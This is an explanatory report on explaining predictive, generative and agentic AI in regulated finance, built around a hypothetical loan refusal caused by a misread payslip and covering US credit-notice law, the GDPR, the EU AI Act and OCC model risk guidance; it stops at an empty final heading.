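# Explaining predictive, generative and agentic AI in regulated settings

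## Three kinds of model and three things to explain

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system did. For most of its history it has dealt with predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a bank's borrower will repay or whether a hospital's patient will fall ill again. Its best-known techniques work out which inputs raised or lowered a single prediction. Firms in regulated industries now also use generative models, which write text, and agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by choosing actions and calling tools such as databases or other models. Some firms chain all three into a pipeline, a sequence of models and tools that together produce one decision.

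According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions". The regulator also listed lack of explainability among the challenges.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical example, a lender's pipeline has four parts. A language model reads the applicant's payslips and enters the monthly income on a form. Language models produce text from a prompt by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. A classifier, which maps a fixed set of inputs to a score or category, rates the application. An agent gathers the evidence, calls the other models and routes the case to approval, refusal or a member of staff. A second language model drafts the letter to the applicant.

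The classifier computes

f = 100 − 100(D/I) − 10M

where I is monthly income, D is monthly debt payments and M is the number of missed payments. Approval needs 55 points. The applicant should have passed, but the language model that read the payslips swapped two digits of the income.

| | True figures | Figures the classifier received |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (I) | $4,200 | $2,400 |
| Monthly debt payments (D) | $1,260 | $1,260 |
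| Missed payments (M) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of income spent on debt (D/I) | 30% | 52.5% |
| Score | 60 | 37.5 |
| Result | approval | refusal |

Nobody needs special tools to explain a formula this short. It stands in for an opaque model with thousands or millions of parameters, so that anyone can check an explanation method's arithmetic against the formula.

### What counts as an explanation

In this report, an explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output or action, made for a particular person or purpose. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it more loosely as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This definition deliberately does not require the explanation to be correct. Correctness is a separate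 principle, which the paper calls explanation accuracy and much of the literature calls faithfulness. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without naming what actually drove the output.

Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. For the refused loan, "Your debts are too high for your recorded income" accurately describes what the classifier did with the figures it received, but the decision was still wrong. A letter that gave the missed payment as the only reason would sound just as reasonable but would be misleading, because removing the missed payment raises the score only to 47.5, well short of 55.

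At least one official definition of an explanation does not require faithfulness. The March 2025 draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which only has to be sufficient for choosing it. Under the draft's wording, an explanation can express either. Suppose the lender's written policy bars loans to anyone who spends more than half of their income on debt. Citing that policy would justify the refusal, given what the file records, even though the classifier contains no such rule.

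There are two ways to try to explain a predictive model faithfully. One is to use a readable model, whose full rule a person can follow, such as a scorecard, a small decision tree, or an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input. The other is to keep an opaque model and compute a "post hoc" explanation after it has given its output. Post hoc explanations include Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

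Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single output. For the loan model, a global explanation would show that each missed payment deducts ten points and each percentage point of income spent on debt deducts one. A local explanation would show that the applicant lost 52.5 points for debt and ten for the missed payment. A readable model provides both, since anyone can run a single case through the rule, but an after-the-fact explanation of one refusal may not hold for the next applicant. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that developers, validators and regulators mostly care about the whole model, while customers mostly care about their own case.

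### Official words with opposite meanings

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that regulators have no common definition of "explainability". US agencies ask how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", while the OECD's principles concern whether the people affected can understand how the system arrived at the outcome. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A technical report on input weights might meet the first definition but not the other two.

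The term "interpretability" adds to the trouble because sources distinguish it from explainability in different ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. NIST's AI risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, uses "explainability" for how the output was produced and "interpretability" for why it was produced and what it means to the user. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, defines interpretability as how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user, and explainability as how easily someone can understand the process behind it.

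Even a single standards body has changed its definition of explainability. The ISO definition reproduced in guidance from ITI (2022), a technology trade association, describes it as a system's ability to "express important factors" behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The specification that ISO/IEC published in 2025 defines it as the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The older definition does not specify which humans have to understand. A list of factors that makes sense to a data scientist but not to a loan applicant might meet it, though the list would fail the newer definition if the applicant is the audience.

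A bank that asks a vendor for an "interpretable" model may receive documentation of the model's inner workings or a plain-language explanation of its outputs, depending on which paper's definition the vendor follows. It is safer for the bank to describe what it needs. "Explainability" can keep its broad ISO/IEC sense, "readable" can describe a model whose rule a person can follow, and "interpretability" can be reserved for quotations and discussion of other people's schemes.

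### A mapping, a text and a trajectory

The thing to be explained depends on the kind of model. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictive case as a fixed mapping, y = f(x). For the loan classifier, x is the list of three figures and y is the score. The same x always gives the same y, so an analyst can change one figure, keep the others the same and see the effect on the score. Restoring the income to $4,200 raises the score from 37.5 to 60, so the misreading lowered the applicant's score by 22.5 points.

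A language model gives a probability distribution over texts, p(text | prompt), and the output is one sample from it. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a random draw picks among the likely ones. The output may therefore vary even when the input does not, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. Suppose the payslip reader would write $4,200 in nine runs out of ten and $2,400 in the tenth. Explaining why the model made $2,400 possible would only partly explain why this applicant got it, because chance also played a part. The refusal letter is hard to explain for a different reason. It contains several claims, each of which may rest on a different document or on none, and there is no single number whose change an analyst could attribute to the various inputs.

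With an agent the thing to explain is a whole run. Chaduvula and colleagues write it as a trajectory,

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state, a is an action such as a tool call, and o is what the agent observes in return. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, add how each action comes about: the model produces it from the entire history up to that point, including its own earlier actions. In the loan case the agent requests the payslip figure, receives $2,400, sends it to the classifier, receives 37.5 and routes the case to refusal. A reviewer would want to know why the agent never compared $2,400 with the deposits on the applicant's bank statement. That question concerns a step the agent did not take.

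A method built for y = f(x) is hard to apply here because it needs a fixed list of inputs and the freedom to change one while holding the others constant. An agent's later inputs do not exist when the run begins, because its earlier actions help to produce them. If the analyst corrects the income at the second step, the agent may call different tools at the third, so the other inputs can no longer be held constant. An analyst can still explain a single step in isolation. Chaduvula and colleagues accept such explanations, provided they come with the actions available to the agent, its state, and some way of combining the steps into an account of the run.

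Their experiment gives the argument some support. In the predictive half, two classifiers sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT posts, and the team checked whether the ranking of influential words stayed stable after small changes to the text. The ranking was largely stable for the simpler classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and less stable for a small neural network, at 0.61. In the other half, a language model judged runs of an airline customer-service agent on six criteria, such as whether the agent tracked the booking details consistently. The team trained a simple substitute model to predict success from those six judgements, then used Shapley values to rank their influence on its predictions. The ranking was sensible, with alignment to the user's intent first and consistent tracking of state second. However, it described the substitute model across all the runs and could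 not show where any particular run had gone wrong.

That result is limited because the benchmark has only fifty tasks and each whole run is reduced to six yes-or-no marks. Those marks don't record the order of events, so no method using only them could have found the faulty step. The experiment shows what is lost when a run is compressed into a short list of inputs, but not that attribution to the parts of a run is impossible. Other researchers have tried that kind of attribution.

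*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools instead of to inputs. The method runs the agent repeatedly with different subsets of its tools and measures how closely each response resembles the original. With eight tools, an exact answer would take 256 runs, and sampling reduces that to about 130. In a test with four irrelevant tools added, the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts. Horovicz acknowledges that the scores ignore the order in which the agent called its tools and cover only a single prompt and response. In the loan case, the payslip reader would probably score high because removing it would change the outcome a great deal, but it could score just as high if it had misread the payslip.

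Qian and colleagues split the history into components, such as a user's message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, and reveal them to the model one at a time. A component scores highly if adding it makes the agent's final action much more probable. They tested this on eight trajectories they designed themselves, including one in which an agent recommends a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had been worth the money. In the loan pipeline, the largest increase might well come when the score of 37.5 is revealed. That attribution would be correct, but it would not identify the misread payslip a few steps earlier.

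So attribution can work on an agent once someone has decided how to divide the run into pieces, and that choice determines which question the attribution answers. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines the general task as ranking the earlier components of a run by their contribution to a behaviour. According to the paper, researchers cannot yet compare the methods consistently across behaviours and kinds of run. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, instead build the explanation from the trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent did and received.

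### One kind of explainability for each kind of model

At a 2024 Forrester summit, the research firm's analyst Brandon Purcell offered practitioners a simpler guide that matches each kind of model with its own kind of explainability, as reported in TechTarget's *Explainable AI systems build trust, mitigate regulatory risk*. Purcell recommended transparency for predictive models, especially in high-risk uses, through "glass-box" techniques that let users see how the model reached its prediction. For lower-risk uses, Purcell suggested interpretability, for instance through partial dependence plots, which show how a model's output changes with one input. Purcell called generative models "inherently opaque" and recommended traceability, which means documenting the entire system, including the vendor's account of training data, evaluation and known limitations. For agents, Purcell recommended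 reproducibility, which means re-creating outputs from similar inputs, along with long practice in simulation before deployment.

The scheme's main point, that the three kinds of model need different treatment, is right. Its choice of treatment for each still needs testing, and the refused loan gives some grounds for doubt. Purcell's examples of lower-risk use include telling a customer why a loan application failed. But Debevoise note that US credit law entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, which a plot of the model's general behaviour does not supply. Documentation of the payslip reader might record its typical error rate but not which line of this payslip the $2,400 came from. Reproducing the decision would not reveal a consistent misreading, because the pipeline would refuse the applicant every time. Running the case again with the income corrected, which brings the score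 to 60, would expose the mistake.

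## Reasons owed to the person affected

A refused applicant cannot rerun the lender's pipeline with the right income and has to rely on what the lender discloses. The law sets a minimum for that disclosure. A refusal letter that gives "income insufficient" as its only reason would probably fail to meet every duty below, though not always on the same ground. The duties also differ in how much they would help the applicant discover the misread payslip.

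### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and the official comments on it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal notice must be in writing and either give specific reasons or disclose the applicant's right to them. Applicants who receive only the disclosure have 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the creditor then has 30 days to supply them. However, a creditor that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks.

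The reasons must be specific and must "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. The regulation expressly rules out answering that the creditor acted on its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A true statement such as "You scored 37.5 and needed 55" would therefore be insufficient.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is in effect a requirement of faithfulness. The lender's written debt policy would therefore not be an acceptable reason, because the classifier does not apply it, even though it would count as an explanation under the draft ISO/IEC specification. A creditor must also disclose a principal reason even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The comments give "age of automobile"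 as an example.

The duty is otherwise light. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough without "too short". No fixed number of reasons is required, although according to the comments more than four are unlikely to help. Creditors may also choose among several methods of identifying the principal reasons from a score.

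"Income insufficient" resembles an entry on one of the sample refusal forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The form's checklist has three entries about income: "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Unable to verify income". The loan classifier never receives the amount requested and uses income only to calculate the share that goes to debt, so the accurate entry is "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Appendix C warns creditors that checking "the closest identifiable factor" does not satisfy the duty. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

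The form already offers a more accurate phrase, so the lender would seem to have a weak argument if it replied that income is one of the classifier's three inputs and that it need not explain how an input affected the decision. "Unable to verify income" would be false because nobody tried to verify it.

Even a letter with the right entry would not reveal the mistake. The accuracy requirement concerns the factors that the creditor considered, and the classifier did consider an income of $2,400. The rules on reasons do not require the lender to print that figure, and without it the applicant might assume that the lender is strict. Adding the line "recorded monthly income: $2,400" would let the applicant spot the error.

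In a pipeline, more than one component may contribute to a refusal. The comments cover creditors that combine a scoring system with a judgmental review. If the application fails on its score, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If it passes on its score but fails the review, they must come from the review. If the score falls in a grey band and the creditor refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both.

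In the loan example, the score alone decided the case, so the reasons come from the classifier's factors. If the lender instead sent every score between 50 and 60 to an agent for a second look, then by analogy with the grey band, a refusal would also require reasons from the agent's review, and the lender would need a faithful account of that review. How the comments apply to an agent is not settled, because they describe a judgmental system by referring to "the person making the decision". But it would be hard to argue that no reasons are due, since the Act and the regulation apply to "all methods of credit evaluation", according to the official comments as the Federal Reserve reproduces them.

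### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, both of which it has since withdrawn. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau concluded that creditors may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific, accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some opaque models.

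The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons for credit decisions. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, the bureau wrote, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not comply with the law, even if the creditor saw profession as a sign of future income. Likewise, a creditor that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment or goods, not just "purchasing history".

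The bureau withdrew both circulars, effective 12 May 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It explained that it would now issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau withdrew 67 documents in the notice and did not question the content of any of them there.

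The withdrawal has a limited effect. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements, and the wording they relied on is in the statute, the regulation and the official comments. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce federal consumer financial law. Lenders have lost an express warning about validating after-the-fact explanations, but the accuracy requirement still supports validation, because a creditor that cannot check an approximation against its model cannot know whether the reasons it sends out are accurate.

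The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major federal rules for Congress, lists the rule's three subjects in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026): disparate impact (policies that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. The list does not include notices of refusal, and the official comments on reasons kept their wording after the rule took effect. Two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the case challenges the same three sets of changes. The suit's outcome should therefore not affect what a refused applicant must receive.

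### Meaningful information about the logic involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

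Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, as AlgoSoc recounted. The Court of Justice settled much of that disagreement on 27 February 2025.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit reference firm Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances insufficient. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy excused it from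 disclosing more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not disclosed enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that the firm had already met its obligation, although the firm had provided nothing further.

CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing the challenge asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's answer.

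The Court of Justice of the European Union instead requires the firm to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the firm used and how, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

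The Court's test is whether the person affected can understand and challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm alone does not meet it, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes in its account of the ruling that a detailed description of every step does not meet it either. This is because Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Most people could not follow a complex formula, and a full account of every step would be too long. The expert's list would have helped a specialist check the score, but the test concerns the person affected.

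"Income insufficient" fails that test because it does not identify the data or explain their use. The loan formula would also fail on its own, short as it is, since it contains none of the applicant's figures. A better answer would be a few sentences long:

> The three figures we used were a monthly income of $2,400, monthly debt payments of $1,260 and one missed payment. Your score was too low mainly because debt payments took up 52.5% of the income we recorded. We would have approved you with the same debts and payment record if your monthly income had been $3,600 or more.

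The last figure comes from setting the score equal to the pass mark and solving 100 − 100(1,260/I) − 10 = 55, which gives I = 3,600. An applicant who earns $4,200 would see at once that something had gone wrong, because the answer includes both the income figure that the lender misread and the threshold that the applicant's true income exceeds. Regulation B does not require the lender to supply either one.

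The ruling also limits the use of trade secrecy as a defence. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A lender whose vendor keeps the classifier's workings confidential therefore cannot rely on the contract alone to withhold the information. In many cases the conflict may not arise, since the sample answer above explains the refusal without disclosing the formula.

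In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade body for credit-scoring firms to raise awareness of the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The law may still change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would reword Article 22. A firm should therefore check the text in force before designing a process around it.

The GDPR right has a gap that matters for pipelines. It clearly applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment extended that category to some scores on which another firm relies heavily. But if someone at the lender had properly considered the application before refusing it, the applicant might have no claim to this information.

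### The role of the AI system

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of the cases in that gap. It applies when a firm that uses a high-risk AI system (the "deployer") makes a decision "on the basis of the output", even if the decision is not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

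The right covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants and price life and health insurance. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity.

Someone who qualifies can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the ..." and of the main elements of the decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* defines neither phrase and sets no deadline for the answer. On a natural reading, the system's role includes what it produced, at what stage, and how much the outcome depended on it. Someone refused a loan would want to know whether the loan officer had seen the score, could have overruled it, and had any other evidence. The European consumer organisation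 BEUC (2026) wants explanations to also include the system's purpose and the specific data used, so that consumers can recognise a violation of their rights. That is an advocate's reading, but it fits the Court's approach to the GDPR.

"Income insufficient" gives at most one element of the decision and does not mention an AI system. A fuller answer would explain that software read the income from the payslip, that a classifier scored the application at 37.5 against a pass mark of 55, and that an agent then refused it without review by staff. Whether the lender must mention the payslip reader could depend on what "the AI system" covers. If the term covers only the classifier, the lender could describe the system's role without saying how the income reached it, but if it covers the whole pipeline, the lender should mention the payslip reader too. The lender should state the recorded income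 in either case, because it is surely one of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. For the fully automated loan refusal, the right to an explanation would therefore come mainly from the GDPR, although it does not expressly require an account of the system's role. Article 86 adds the most when a person makes the decision with a model's help. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI changed the dates for some high-risk duties, but the Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 86.

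### Employers, landlords and insurers

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to lenders and anyone else who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit reference agency's file on a person. The CFPB listed employers, landlords and insurers among those the Act covers. An insurer that refuses a policy partly because of a credit report must therefore send a notice, whether an underwriter or an agent made the decision. If the insurer used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four, in order of importance.

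The sample credit notices in Appendix C also name the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency did not make the decision, and explain that the person can obtain a free copy and dispute errors. This helps people find mistakes at the source. It would do little for the loan applicant, because the applicant supplied the payslip and the error arose inside the lender's pipeline. But if the missed payment came from a credit report, the lender would owe this notice as well, and "income insufficient" would contain none of the required information.

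The key factors also differ from the reasons Regulation B requires because they explain the credit score, which may come from another company's model and be only one input to the decision. In its comments, the CFPB therefore warns lenders that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal.

### Duties that follow the decision

Almost everything in the table applies to the decision, whatever system or person makes it. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a neural network, or its loan officer with an agent, still owes a refused applicant the principal reasons. For anyone building a pipeline, this means starting from each possible refusal and checking that every component that could cause it can supply its share of the reasons. Explaining the classifier will not be enough if another component can also cause a refusal.

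The FCRA's key factors are the clearest exception, since they are specific to a particular score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is a partial exception. The right arises only if a listed AI system contributed to the decision, but the person then receives an explanation of the decision as well as of the system's role. Article 12(3) of the GDPR sets the one-month limit, which a firm can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests.

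| Duty | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Refused credit applicant | Specific, accurate principal reasons | 30 days from a completed application, or 30 days from a request if the first notice gave only the right to reasons | Decision |
| FCRA notice | Person facing adverse action based on a consumer report | Source of the report, rights to a copy and to dispute it, any credit score used and its key factors | No fixed number of days; due when the firm takes adverse action | Decision, except the key factors, which attach to the scoring model |
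| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Person subject to a solely automated decision, on request | Which data the firm used and how, and the procedure and principles actually applied | Normally one month from the request | Decision |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Person subject to a solely automated decision based on contract or consent | Human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | None stated in the article | Decision |
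| AI Act Article 86 | Person adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Decision, if a listed system contributed |

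## Evidence owed to supervisors and auditors

A refused applicant wants the reasons for one decision. A bank supervisor who learned that the payslip reader had turned $4,200 into $2,400 would also ask how many other applicants were affected, who tested the reader before the lender relied on it, and why the agent let the figure through. To answer these questions, the lender needs evidence about the whole pipeline, such as test results and records of past cases. Auditors check that this evidence exists and that the firm follows its own procedures. Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, asks insurers to tailor explanations to their audience, since auditors and supervisors need more technical detail than policyholders do.

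A firm's duties to applicants depend mostly on the decision, while the evidence it must show its supervisor depends more on the type of AI system. US bank regulators treat a classifier very differently from a language model or an agent.

### Explainability in the older guidelines

Model risk management is the set of procedures financial firms use to validate, document and monitor their models. In their September 2025 survey, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk management guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly, but firms would struggle to follow the others without it. Under many of the guidelines, directors and senior managers are expected to understand the models well enough to challenge them. Documentation has to set out a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations,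 and validators who did not build the model have to judge whether its design is sound.

A validator could read the loan formula and object that it deducts ten points for a missed payment whether the applicant missed it last month or six years ago. This flaw would be harder to find in an opaque model, such as a neural network with thousands of parameters, because the validator would have no such rule to read and would have to test the model instead.

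The guidelines also ask firms to rate each model's risk and to apply stricter procedures to the riskier ones. The rating depends on how much the firm relies on the model, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs are and how it could affect customers. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority lists lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex. An opaque model that decides loans will therefore probably get a high rating and need more frequent and intensive validation, which its opacity makes difficult. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that the guidelines "somewhat ironically" make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

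This may be less perverse than it sounds, because a lender that finds the demands too heavy can switch to a readable classifier, and supervisors may be glad if it does. But the lender cannot replace its payslip reader with a scorecard, because no scorecard can read a payslip. It has to offer other evidence about the payslip reader, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose safeguards for models that firms cannot fully explain.

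Switzerland's FINMA examined explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, auditors or FINMA itself, according to the same survey. To judge whether an application's results were plausible and robust, it looked at what drove them or at how the application behaved under different conditions. The lender could produce evidence of the second kind by running its reader on several hundred payslips with known incomes, in different layouts and scan qualities, and counting the errors. A supervisor could then estimate how often to expect a mistake like the $2,400 the reader wrote for this applicant, though the test would not explain why the reader made it.

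### What counts as a model in US banking

The American guidelines in that survey no longer apply, because on 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2.

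The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic rules that don't use such theories. The guidance also leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

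The definition covers very little of the loan pipeline. The classifier counts as a model if the lender derived its weights from past borrowers' repayment records. If a manager simply decided that a missed payment should take ten points off the score, the formula might count as simple arithmetic and fall outside the definition. The rule that refuses any application scoring below 55 is probably outside too, since it is deterministic. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it leaves out the payslip reader and the letter writer, which are generative, and the agent.

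A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely, validate its classifier and find nothing wrong, because the classifier correctly scored the income it received. A thorough validator would still trace the income figures back to the reader, but the guidance would offer no principles for what to do next.

Even for the classifier, the guidance is a weak source of duties. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many complex models may also find it relevant.

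The OCC withdrew several older documents at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the 2021 model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC had told examiners in that booklet to assess whether banks took explainability into account when they rated their models.

In the press release that accompanied the guidance, the OCC (2026) announced that all three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

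### A framework for examiners

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers generative and agentic systems, on 4 November 2026, but addressed it to its own examiners. The title comes from an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October. The OCC uses the term for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes ordinary credit classifiers. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

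According to a footnote, the principles in the April guidance apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic models. Credit decisions are the first use the framework lists.

The framework has even less legal force than the guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks will surely read it anyway because it indicates what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

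Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from failure or misuse grows, however simple or sophisticated the technology. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. In the loan pipeline, the payslip reader and the letter writer might be the same language model, but the payslip reader should have tighter controls because its figure goes into the score unchecked. The letter cannot change the outcome, though a false reason in it would breach Regulation B. The agent should probably have the tightest controls, since it can refuse an applicant without a person's approval.

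The framework treats explainability mainly as a factor in rating the risk of an AI use. Morrison Foerster list it alongside eight others, including reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity and effects on customers. Including explainability partly restores the checks set out for examiners in the withdrawn booklet. The framework also notes that complex, opaque AI systems may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, but stresses that the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

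Several of the framework's sixteen components apply to the misread payslip more directly than the explainability factor does. One is the suggestion that a bank may document, before deployment, what a system is allowed to do, what data it can use and when a person has to review its work. A lender following this suggestion might require review whenever the income on the form differs from the deposits on the bank statement by more than a tenth. Under that rule, the agent would have sent this case to a member of staff.

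The framework includes data that the system creates, such as outputs and logs, under data governance. It also mentions lineage, meaning where a piece of data came from. The $2,400 is this kind of data because a language model produced it. It looks like a fact about the applicant by the time it reaches the classifier, but an examiner could ask to see the payslip behind it.

The monitoring component covers rare but harmful events as well as average performance. If the reader copies 99.9% of incomes correctly, a lender with 50,000 applications a year would still enter about fifty wrong incomes, some of which would lead to wrongful refusals. Most managers would nevertheless find a report of 99.9% accuracy reassuring.

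The framework also distinguishes two forms of human control. With a "human in the loop", someone approves an output before the bank acts on it. With a "human on the loop", someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The loan pipeline had neither for this applicant. A monitor who saw only scores would have had little chance of spotting the error, because a score of 37.5 is not unusual.

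The OCC groups testing, documentation and internal audit under "Assurance", which concerns evidence that the controls keep working. An examiner who follows this part of the framework will ask whether the bank tested the reader and who reviewed the test, but may never ask why the reader produced a particular figure. The table shows where each part of the pipeline falls and gives examples of suitable evidence.

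| Part of the pipeline | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework | Evidence an examiner might ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader | Outside | Main focus | Error rate on payslips with known incomes; the source of each figure |
| Classifier | Inside, if it rests on statistics | Secondary | Validation report; the basis for its weights |
| Agent | Outside | Main focus | Permitted actions; the cases it must pass to staff |
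| Letter writer | Outside | Main focus | Checks that the reasons match the classifier's factors |

### What examiners actually ask

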